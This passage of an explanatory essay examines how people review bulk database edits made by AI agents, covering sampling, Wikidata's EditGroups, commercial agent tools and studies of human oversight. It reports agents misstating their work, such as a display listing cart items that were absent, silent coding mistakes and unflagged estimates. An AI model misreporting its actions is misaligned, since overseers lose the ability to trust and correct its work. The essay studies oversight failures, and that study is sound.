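All these calculations assume a random draw, in which every row has a known chance of selection. If the user instead asks the agent for 50 examples of its work, those chances are unknown and may be zero for some rows. The agent might well choose 50 French contacts because they illustrate the instruction clearly. Those edits would all be correct, but even 500 such examples wouldn't help the user check the contact in Brazil.

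This can happen even if the agent isn't hiding anything. People also choose typical examples when they explain what they have done. If the agent picked the edits it was least sure of, the user might find more errors, but the error rate in those rows would probably be higher than in the whole batch.

The first 50 rows are no substitute either. An agent that loses part of its instruction during a long job, as OpenClaw apparently did with Summer Yue's inbox, may get the early records right and the later ones wrong. It is safer to have a separate program draw the rows after the agent finishes, so the agent can't take extra care over them.

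### Choosing the rows most likely to be wrong

When the aim is to find errors rather than count them, a random sample wastes most of the reviewer's time on correct rows. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to choose better samples. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, answered questions from four benchmarks. The answers arrived in 250 rounds of ten, and an editor could review at most five per round, confirming or correcting each one. The selection method received no feedback on whether the answers it skipped were right.

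Benchmark answer keys were used in place of the editor to judge whether answers needed correcting. A human annotator checked 200 answers and agreed with the keys in 96.5% of cases.

The study compared four ways of selecting answers:

- Random scores: each answer gets a random number.
- Model scores: Llama estimates the probability that each answer needs correcting.
- Learned scores: a small program turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a classifier learns from the editor's decisions which ones tend to be wrong.
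- Direct choice: Llama sees all ten answers and picks which to send.

The methods sent different numbers of answers to the editor, so the fairest comparison is the share of reviewed answers that needed correcting.

| Benchmark | All answers | Random scores | Direct choice | Model scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0% | 25.3% | 43.7% | 47.3% | 46.7% |
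| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 47.4% | 46.6% | 46.5% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| PopQA (facts) | 55.6% | 57.1% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 46.0% | 46.4% | 44.8% | 57.6% | 58.9% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Llama did no better than random selection when it chose which of its own answers to send. A second model, Qwen3 32B, beat random selection on all four benchmarks, by 2 to 15 percentage points, when it chose directly. Selecting answers by the learned scores was clearly better than random with both models, but with Llama this method still skipped between 143 and 824 wrong answers per benchmark, out of 2,500 answers in all.

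These results are a poor guide to a batch in which 0.1% of the edits are wrong. With Llama, even the best method on each benchmark made errors only 1.3 to 1.8 times as common among the reviewed answers as among all answers. With 27% of the answers wrong, no method could have made them even four times as common. To give a particular stray edit an even chance of being among 50 reviewed rows, a method would have to make it 40 times as likely to be picked as a random draw would. The classifier also needs errors to learn from, and the invented batch has only four, compared with more than 500 in the MATH-500 run.

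The three scoring methods share a control that would cause another problem. An answer goes to the editor only if its score is above a threshold α, and the budget allows it. After round t, the threshold becomes

α_{t+1} = max(0, α_t + γ(c_t − ε))

Here c_t is the share of reviewed answers that turned out to be fine (or zero if the editor reviewed none), ε is the share the user will tolerate, and γ is the step size, 0.1 in the main experiments. Too many correct answers therefore make the method more selective. Mirrokni and colleagues proved that the average of c_t over T rounds can't exceed

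ε + (1 + γ) / (γT)

For Llama on three of the benchmarks, ε was about 0.5. In the invented batch, almost every reviewed edit would be correct, so c_t would be 1 in nearly every round with any review. To keep the average near 0.5, the method would have to review nothing in almost half the rounds. That makes sense for its intended purpose of collecting corrections that could help train a model, but not for a user who wants to find the last few errors in a good batch.

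Checking only targeted rows also can't show how many errors remain in the skipped ones. Mirrokni and colleagues could count those errors only because they had an answer key for every question. A user without an answer key could devote some checks to a random sample of the skipped edits, which would amount to an elusion test.

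## Batches in working record systems: Wikidata and CluedIn

Wikidata is a public database that anyone can edit, and its editors had tools to inspect and undo whole batches of edits years before companies let AI agents edit customer records. It stores facts as statements such as "Lou Reed, place of birth, New York". It has over 120 million entities, according to *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025).

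Bots, programs that make simple, repetitive edits, account for 52% of all Wikidata edits, according to *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023). Many of the other edits are bulk edits too. Piscopo's *Wikidata* (2018) reports that about 60% of human edits came through semi-automated tools, which fewer than 5% of human editors used. One of these tools, QuickStatements, adds every statement listed in a file.

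### How EditGroups identifies a batch

Wikidata's own software records each edit individually. Since 2018, a separate tool called EditGroups has regrouped edits into batches using the short summary attached to each edit. QuickStatements writes a batch number, such as "batch #9435", into every summary, and EditGroups collects the edits that share a number. OpenRefine adds a link to EditGroups for the same purpose.

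The result is only as reliable as the summaries. Antonin Delpeuch, who developed EditGroups, lists several of its weaknesses in *Create a Edit group extension*, a discussion on Wikimedia's issue tracker, Phabricator. Someone can add an unrelated edit to a batch by imitating its summary, although normally only from the account that started the batch. If EditGroups stops receiving Wikidata's stream of changes for too long, it misses edits and can't easily recover them. Comparing copies of the database made before and after the job would avoid both problems, but on a database with thousands of editors it would also pick up everyone else's changes.

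### What the batch page shows

According to EditGroups' *Batch tagging*, each batch has basic statistics, such as the number of edits and of new entities, and three types of tag:

- Action tags give the type of edit, such as adding a statement or removing a description.
- Language tags give the languages in which the batch changed names or descriptions.
- Property tags give the properties, such as place of birth, for which the batch added statements.

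The tags group edits coarsely and are meant to help people spot problems without reviewing individual edits. EditGroups takes most tags from the edit summaries. But some edits can change anything on an item without naming it in the summary. EditGroups opens only a sample of these, on the assumption that a batch generally makes the same sort of change throughout. A property that occurs only in edits outside the sample gets no tag.

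Suppose the 4,000 contacts were Wikidata items, and the agent replaced each value by removing the old statement and adding a new one. If the edit summaries named the properties, the batch would have an Email tag as well as the expected Region tag, and the user could find error C. Otherwise, the Email tag would appear only if EditGroups sampled the contact with that error. Error A would stay hidden either way, because the Region tag is the same whether the new value is EMEA or APAC. Errors B and E would have the same tags as the correct edits, and error D would not be in the batch.

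EditGroups also counts how many of a batch's edits people have since undone. EditGroups' *Reverting batches* treats a high count as a sign that the whole batch may have a problem. Software can't get this information from the edits themselves, since it depends on what readers thought of them. The count can be too low, though, because it omits edits that people reversed with Wikidata's rollback function or by deleting a statement by hand.

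Wikidata also has stated rules, but they apply to the whole database rather than to a batch. Piscopo describes a bot, KrBot, that has regularly scanned Wikidata since 2013 and reported statements that break the rules for their property. If such a rule linked each country to its region, the report would list errors A, B and D. It would include the missed Kenyan contact because the scan doesn't depend on who edited what.

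### Undoing a batch as a whole

According to a feature request on Wikimedia Phabricator, EditGroups can also start a partly filled-in discussion page for a batch and undo all of the batch's edits. The undo is a new batch that tries to reverse each edit, skipping any that EditGroups has recorded as already undone. A later change to the same item can make a reversal fail, but EditGroups continues with the others. Only administrators can undo a batch that created or deleted entities, because anyone else could reverse only part of it.

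Users cannot undo only some of the edits in a batch, though the documentation mentions selective undo as a possible improvement. A user who found the four stray edits in the batch of 4,000 would have to fix them by hand or undo the whole batch and lose nearly 4,000 correct changes. Undoing everything makes sense when most of a batch is wrong.

Custom software can reverse changes more selectively. Wikimedia Commons' *Mass revert computer-aided tagging* describes how a bot processed 1,488,983 changes that people had made to an image library with a tagging tool. After a community discussion, the bot checked each change and skipped it if someone had already removed the tag or if the person who added it had opted out.

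People may also take more risks with a batch if they expect to be able to undo it, but the undo function broke around March 25, 2024. By May 22, people had tried to undo 74 batches, with 93,735 edits in total, and had succeeded with three. Delpeuch warned that the tool gave a false impression that batches could be undone. The function worked again on June 13, according to Delpeuch's activity log, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pintoch (Antonin Delpeuch)*. That autumn, Delpeuch reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *The EditGroups tool needs new maintainer(s)* that the server was still interrupting some reversals, probably because they used too much memory.

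### Trial runs for bots

Before running a bot on Wikidata, an operator has to describe the task on a public page and ask for permission. The operator often also has to make 50 to 250 test edits. Other editors look at these, ask questions and say whether they support the request. After approval, the operator must keep checking the bot's edits and stop the bot at once if it does damage.

*Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studied 681 of these requests, of which 600 succeeded. On average, five people took part in each. Of the 81 requests that failed, 35 did so because the operator stopped responding, which was the most common reason.

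Some trials reveal faults. The bot Phenobot was supposed to correct species names, but it introduced errors, and editors doubted its source and asked for its edits to be reversed. The operator then stopped responding for two years, and the request to run the bot failed. Editors also turned down three operators who wanted to run a bot that updated links, partly because the operators dealt with its bugs by reversing its mistakes by hand.

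A trial can easily miss a rare mistake. A random sample of 250 of the 4,000 contacts would have only a 23% chance of including any of the four stray edits, and the chance may be lower if the operator chooses the items. A trial with no errors is also weaker evidence of reliability for an agent that decides record by record than for a bot with a fixed script.

### A batch matched to the wrong people

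The approval process is for bots, but editors can also upload batches from their own accounts. In *Download reversions?*, a thread on OpenRefine's forum, the user Rachel_Helps describes a batch that went wrong. Rachel_Helps had used OpenRefine to match a table of people to existing Wikidata items, so that the upload would add information to the right ones. The table had about 2,400 matched items, though some had too little data to produce an edit. About 1,300 of the matches came from OpenRefine's matching tool, and at least several hundred of those were wrong.

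Other Wikidata editors noticed that some of the information was about the wrong person and undid those edits. Before an upload, OpenRefine lets users preview the batch and highlights possible problems, but it presumably wouldn't flag a well-formed statement about the wrong person. These errors were inliers, like the phone numbers of the two customers called Maria Silva.

Rachel_Helps didn't undo the whole batch, which would have removed the correct edits as well. Another forum member suggested exporting the edit list from EditGroups, where a "reverted" column marks each undone edit. Rachel_Helps could then link that list to the original table, separate the undone edits from those still in place, and check the remaining matches. Rachel_Helps also removed all the links the batch had added as official websites, and wrote that the test batch should have been smaller.

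In *I need to reverse all Wikibase uploads/QIDs*, undoing everything was the right choice for EllyL. OpenRefine had reported that EllyL's uploads failed when they had gone through, so each new attempt created another set of duplicate items. Wikidata editors were upset, and EllyL asked for all six repeats to be removed.

Readers aren't always the first to notice a mistake. In *Sorry for a bot edit escaping its supposed borders (adding website tags)*, Konieczny reports an error he discovered in his own bot on OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. It resembles error B on a larger scale. The bot was cleared to run only in Poland and the United States, but the final code never checked the location, and it added or improved about 2,400 website addresses elsewhere. His spot checks found the addresses correct, so someone who looked only at the new values would have seen nothing wrong. It took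 him a few months to find time to write the cleanup code. He then began asking the affected communities whether to keep the edits.

### AI agents in company databases

CluedIn sells software that merges a company's data into "golden records", one for each customer or product. CluedIn's *View and revert changes made by AI agent* describes a page for each job an agent has run, with a tab that lists the records the job modified. To see the old and new values, the user opens a record, goes to its History tab and expands the entry for the job.

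The list of affected records therefore contains less information than an edit list. A user with 4,000 edited contacts would have to open each record to see what an edit list shows in 4,001 lines. CluedIn's instructions don't describe any counts by value, groups or flags that could help the user choose which records to open first.

They do describe two ways to undo a job's changes. One button reverts all of them, and the user can also revert only the changes to a single record. Reverting a single record is more precise than what EditGroups offers, and it would suit errors A, B and E. For error C, it would restore the correct email address but apparently also change the Region back from EMEA to Africa.

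Recruitly, which makes software for recruitment agencies, asks for approval before its data-cleaning agent starts. According to Recruitly's *How we built a Data Agent that cleans millions of recruitment records*, the user picks a saved search or the entire database and chooses what to fix. Someone with authority then receives an email that gives the records, the actions and the requester's name, and must click to approve the job. The agent sends records to a language model one at a time. Recruitly stores each record's original and changed data side by side, and says users can restore one record without affecting the others.

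An approver can tell from the approval email that a job covers the wrong records. If the user had searched for contacts by their old Region, as the agent in the invented batch apparently did, the approver might notice that the instruction was about countries. But the approver can't spot a wrong new value in the email, as someone could in HubSpot's dry run, because no new values exist yet.

When the job ends, Recruitly reports how many records succeeded, had nothing to update or failed (98,500, 1,200 and 300 in the company's example). If the user had searched by country and the agent had then skipped the Kenyan contact, the report might show 3,999 successes and one record with nothing to update, which would be a useful clue to error D. Errors A, C and E would count as successes. Recruitly says the agent does get things wrong and that users can see this immediately in the stored data, but users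 would have to be looking at the right record. In the same post, Recruitly calls a bad interpretation applied to 50,000 records "a nightmare to undo".

Salesforce takes a different approach with Agentforce Grid, a workspace that resembles a spreadsheet. Salesforce's *Trying to Scale Beyond ‘One-Off’ AI Tasks?* explains that each record is a row and each step of the AI's work is a column, so users can compare results before the software writes them back to the database. The post describes a customer who had previously run an agent on thousands of sales opportunities, spot-checked a few results and spent more than 50 hours getting the process to work.

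Users choose which fields to import, so they could put a contact's country, city and phone number beside its old and new Region. Errors A, B and E would then be visible without opening any record, but the user would still have to find them among thousands of rows.

| System | What the user sees | Errors that could be found without opening records |
|---|---|---|
| EditGroups | Totals and coarse groups | C, if Email gets a tag |
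| KrBot | Rules with exceptions | A, B and D, if a rule links country and region |
| CluedIn | A list of affected records | None |
| Recruitly | Totals by outcome | D, if the agent skips the contact and reports it |
| Agentforce Grid | A table with a row for each record | A, B and E, by reading thousands of rows |

Wikidata has two of the five kinds of summary, groups and rules with exceptions. The three companies describe none of the five, although a customer who can access the stored old and new values could build a transition table from them.

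### What other readers add

The people who corrected Rachel_Helps's batch could recognize that a statement was about the wrong person, which gave them an advantage over any summary. Someone who knew the contact in Atlanta could catch error E in the same way. Readers who come across one item for their own reasons also don't have to stay alert through thousands of nearly identical edits.

But such readers are much more likely to discover a problem when there are many errors. If each wrong edit independently has a 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that somebody notices at least one of 300 is 95%. People can then look up the rest of the batch, so one reader's correction can lead to hundreds more, while an isolated wrong edit has to be noticed on its own.

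Wikidata also has far more data than its editors can read. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* reports about 24,000 registered and 20,000 anonymous editors a month, or roughly one editor for every 2,700 entities. Piscopo argues that people will probably never see or check most of what bots add, and that there may be "not enough eyeballs".

Errors that software has found can still wait a long time for someone to fix them. In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) looked for items and categories that belonged to two categories that can't overlap, such as abstract entities and concrete objects. They counted about 10 million violations in August 2024. Tracing these to the most general categories involved reduced the list to 14,480, which a small community could check. Of those, 10,656 came from mistakenly classifying genes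 as abstract.

The owner of a private database can't count on strangers to correct it. Colleagues who use a company's records may notice some mistakes, and software could count the edits they undo in each batch, as EditGroups does. A personal inbox usually has only one reader. If an agent puts a message under the wrong label, the sender might be able to recognize the mistake but can't see the label.

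## Whether people find the error: three studies of agent oversight

People may miss a wrong edit even when a summary shows it clearly. Small trials tested both the grouped find-and-replace and the red highlighting, but they took place more than 20 years ago and didn't involve AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three more recent studies of whether people notice an agent's mistakes. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the second and third studies, participants judged answers that an agent had found on the web, so applying those results to bulk edits is an inference.

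### What people missed in the usual display

The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and can also run code and save files. Its display shows the planned steps, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked:

- Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online cart.
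- Save a list of all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site.
- Work out how much a family would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes.

The person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve, not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer.

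In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The display showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. An agent's list of its own actions can be as unreliable as its final report.

### Three shorter summaries

Participants found the step-by-step display long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the answers to finished tasks were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification gave a checklist of requirements for the answer and a list of assumptions the agent had made.

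| Summary | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6:31 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6:30 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8:45 |

Each summary came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to harder questions. But the flowchart may also have done poorly because the agent's process looked reasonable, as participants often wrote when they accepted a wrong answer. An agent's description of its work on the invented batch could look just as reasonable ("I found the contacts in the listed countries and set their Region to EMEA"), and it would fit nearly every edit.

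The list of assumptions is the most promising part for bulk edits. If it included "I took Georgia in the Country field to mean the country", a user with customers in Atlanta might well think of error E. But the agent would first have to identify that assumption, and a script that compares country names doesn't do that.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

The third study compared the ordinary display with a redesigned one, which added the specification to the full record of steps. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

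| | Ordinary display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 4:31 | 3:50 |
| Confidence after recognizing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
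| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages. By those counts, the slight gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms, because people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. People using the ordinary display were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubts were at least a useful warning. That difference disappeared with the redesigned display.

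Twelve people are too few for precise estimates. The effect on the time taken to recognize a wrong answer was −0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no time saved. The effect on confidence after a missed error was 0.85 standard deviations, and the interval only just excluded zero. Many participants also did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the measured differences between the displays.

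Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements made people too confident. The researchers based the marks on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check. A summary of a bulk edit could avoid this by running its checks on the database.

People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. Someone reading a transition table could likewise confirm that the rows add up but miss other errors.

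*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with programming. Its 36 participants worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made a mistake that caused a visible failure, and sometimes made a silent mistake that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent mistakes while feeling highly confident, and some ran generic tests that couldn't have revealed the problem. Error E would be a silent mistake, because it passes all four checks on the Region instruction.

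### How often people miss rare targets

Half of the answers in the third study were wrong, so its participants had good reason to stay suspicious. In the invented batch, only one edit in a thousand is wrong. People tend to miss rare targets (the low-prevalence effect), so errors in the batch would probably be harder to find.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made the effect widely known in 2005 with images that somewhat resembled airport X-rays. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the result with people who looked for tools among other objects. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested expert mammographers in a working clinic. The news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives their miss rates. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* uses millions of trials from Airport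 Scanner, a phone game about screening bags. Its miss rates below come from the detection rates in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

| Study | How often targets appeared | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50% | 7% |
| | 1% | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff | 50% | 10% |
| | 10% | 19% |
| | 2% | 31% |
| Evans and colleagues | Often, in a test set | 12% |
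| | Rarely, in the clinic | 30% |
| Airport Scanner | Each item in over 1% of cases | 8% |
| | Each item in under 0.15% of cases | 73% |

The game most resembles a bulk edit because it had 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of them extremely rare. Someone reviewing the 4,000 contacts must also look for several kinds of error, each of which occurs only once.

The effect may be weaker for someone reviewing edits, because they get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite tests with blood cells and road hazards in which the effect appeared only when participants got feedback after each trial. They also found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that null results went unpublished. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their participants still missed three times as many targets when targets were rarest as when they were most common.

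Suppose someone scrolls through all 4,001 lines of the edit list. Only errors A and C look different from correct edits there, so even a careful reader would not find errors B and E. If the reader has a 70% chance of spotting each of A and C, independently, the chance of finding both is 49%. If the chance of spotting each is 27%, as in the game, the reader would find both 7% of the time and miss both more than half the time.

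One of the main benefits of a good summary may be that the reader doesn't have to search for a rare target. When software groups the edits, errors A and C are two of the five headings.

### Remedies that worked and remedies that didn't

Fleck and Mitroff gave half of their 20 participants a key for correcting the previous answer. When targets appeared 2% of the time, this group missed 27% of them before corrections and 10% after. People had often seen the target but pressed "absent" out of habit. A reviewer who clicks Accept on one edit after another could make the same mistake, and a way to go back would be easy to add.

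Many other remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted when researchers split the display in two, made people wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to point out areas they hadn't looked at. Studies of adding a second searcher have conflicting results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Only one, adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

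Changing the question worked better. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults, in which people picked the item most like the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. This greatly reduced the effect. Becker and colleagues object that, under this method, airport screeners would have to flag something in every bag.

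That objection is much weaker for a bulk edit, because after a false alarm the reviewer has only looked at one record unnecessarily. If a screen shows 40 edits, a reviewer who picks the most suspicious one on each screen would open 100 records. But Becker and colleagues also cite a study in which people first picked an item and then decided whether it was a target, and the effect returned at the second step. A reviewer who can open the full record has more information at that point, which may help.

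Becker and colleagues' remedy was to plant extra targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained a T. Some students also got 50 displays scattered through the task that always contained a T, with feedback after each answer. The others got a block of 50 displays in the middle of the task, half of them with a T, also with feedback. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a further experiment with T and O as targets, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it was planted.

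Software could plant wrong edits in the list a reviewer reads, but not in the database. A few planted changes to APAC might help the reviewer notice error A, but probably not the altered email address in error C. The share of planted edits the reviewer caught would also show how closely they were reading.

### How often anyone reviews a change

A summary is useless if nobody reads it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied 2,870 proposed changes to open-source projects on GitHub that added or edited instruction files for AI agents. One such file, AGENTS.md, tells a coding agent what commands to run and which files to leave alone. A careless line can affect everything the agent does in the project, and no automatic test can determine whether the instructions are sensible.

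In 71.9% of cases, no reviewer made a substantive comment on the instructions. Of these changes, 721 had no usable review, and another 949 had comments on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. The 1,200 that got a relevant comment often got only an approval or a summary. The true rate of review may be even lower, because the study covered only projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and changes with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

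These aren't bulk edits, so the 71.9% doesn't tell us how many people would ignore a summary of a bulk edit. Some reviewers may also have read the instructions and had no comments. But 69% of the changes to instruction files came with changes to other files, usually code, and reviewers seem to have focused on the code. A user who asked for new Regions could overlook the changed email address in the same way.

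Yang and colleagues also gave three coding agents the full projects to review. The agents raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. People's most common concern was that something was missing, and the agents rarely raised it. The scoring gave no credit for valid concerns that people hadn't mentioned, so the low scores don't show that the agents' reviews were worthless.

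### What a fair test would measure

No published study seems to have planted errors in a bulk edit and compared how well different summaries help people find them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes controlled research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial tasks. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) comes closer to the subject, presenting an interface that lets users follow an agent's changes step by step and revise one step without redoing the rest. But if one step changed 4,000 rows, users would still need a summary of that step.

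The invented batch could serve as test material. Each participant would get the instruction, one kind of summary, and access to the edit list and all 10,000 contacts. They would then list the contacts they thought were wrong. Some batches would contain errors A to E and others none, so participants couldn't assume there were errors to find.

To test whether the arrangement of information affects people's decisions, a study should give everyone the same information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did this with two of the four interfaces in its study, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve an agent's actions. The two interfaces contained identical facts, but one listed them by time and the other organized them around their combined consequences.

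Omissions like error D should be among the errors tested. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. Together the reviewers found 93, and the seven they missed were all places where information had been deleted. People might do better, but a test without omissions wouldn't show whether they do.

Participants should also have to say what is wrong with each contact. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026), reviewers labeled 15 altered documents suspicious, but in three cases their reasons applied equally to the genuine versions. Only 14 of all 132 judgments identified a real alteration. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' accuracy figures could include answers that participants were right to reject but rejected for a mistaken reason.

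Planting hundreds of errors would yield much more data from each participant, but it would also change the summaries, because 400 edits to APAC would form a large group instead of appearing as outliers. A higher error rate may also change how carefully reviewers check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews when the researchers told it that 3% of the work was wrong. When they gave it the true figure, 30%, it looked something up every time. Planted errors can also be easier to find than natural ones, according to the same study, so they should resemble mistakes that agents really make.

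The test should report four results for each summary:

- The detection rate, separately for each kind of error.
- The number of correct edits that people wrongly reported.
- The time they took.
- How well their confidence matched what they had missed.

False alarms matter because there are so many correct edits. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts check AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in about a quarter of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, a reviewer who judged all 4,000 edits would find about two of the four stray edits and object to about 400 correct ones. The catch rate also varied with the size of the error, from 29% for the smallest to 55% for the largest, which a single average would hide.

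To measure misplaced confidence, researchers could ask each participant for the probability p that the batch still contains an error they haven't reported. If o is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is

(p − o)²

Someone who overlooks error E gets a penalty of 0.90 if they put the probability of an error at 5%, but 0.16 if they put it at 60%. The person who says 60% has found no more errors, but is more likely to keep looking.

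Such a test would need more people than most of these studies had. If 40% of people find a particular error with one summary and 60% find it with another, researchers would need nearly 100 participants per summary to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing four summaries would take about 400 people, or 200 hours at half an hour each, which is a modest expense for a company whose agents edit customer databases.
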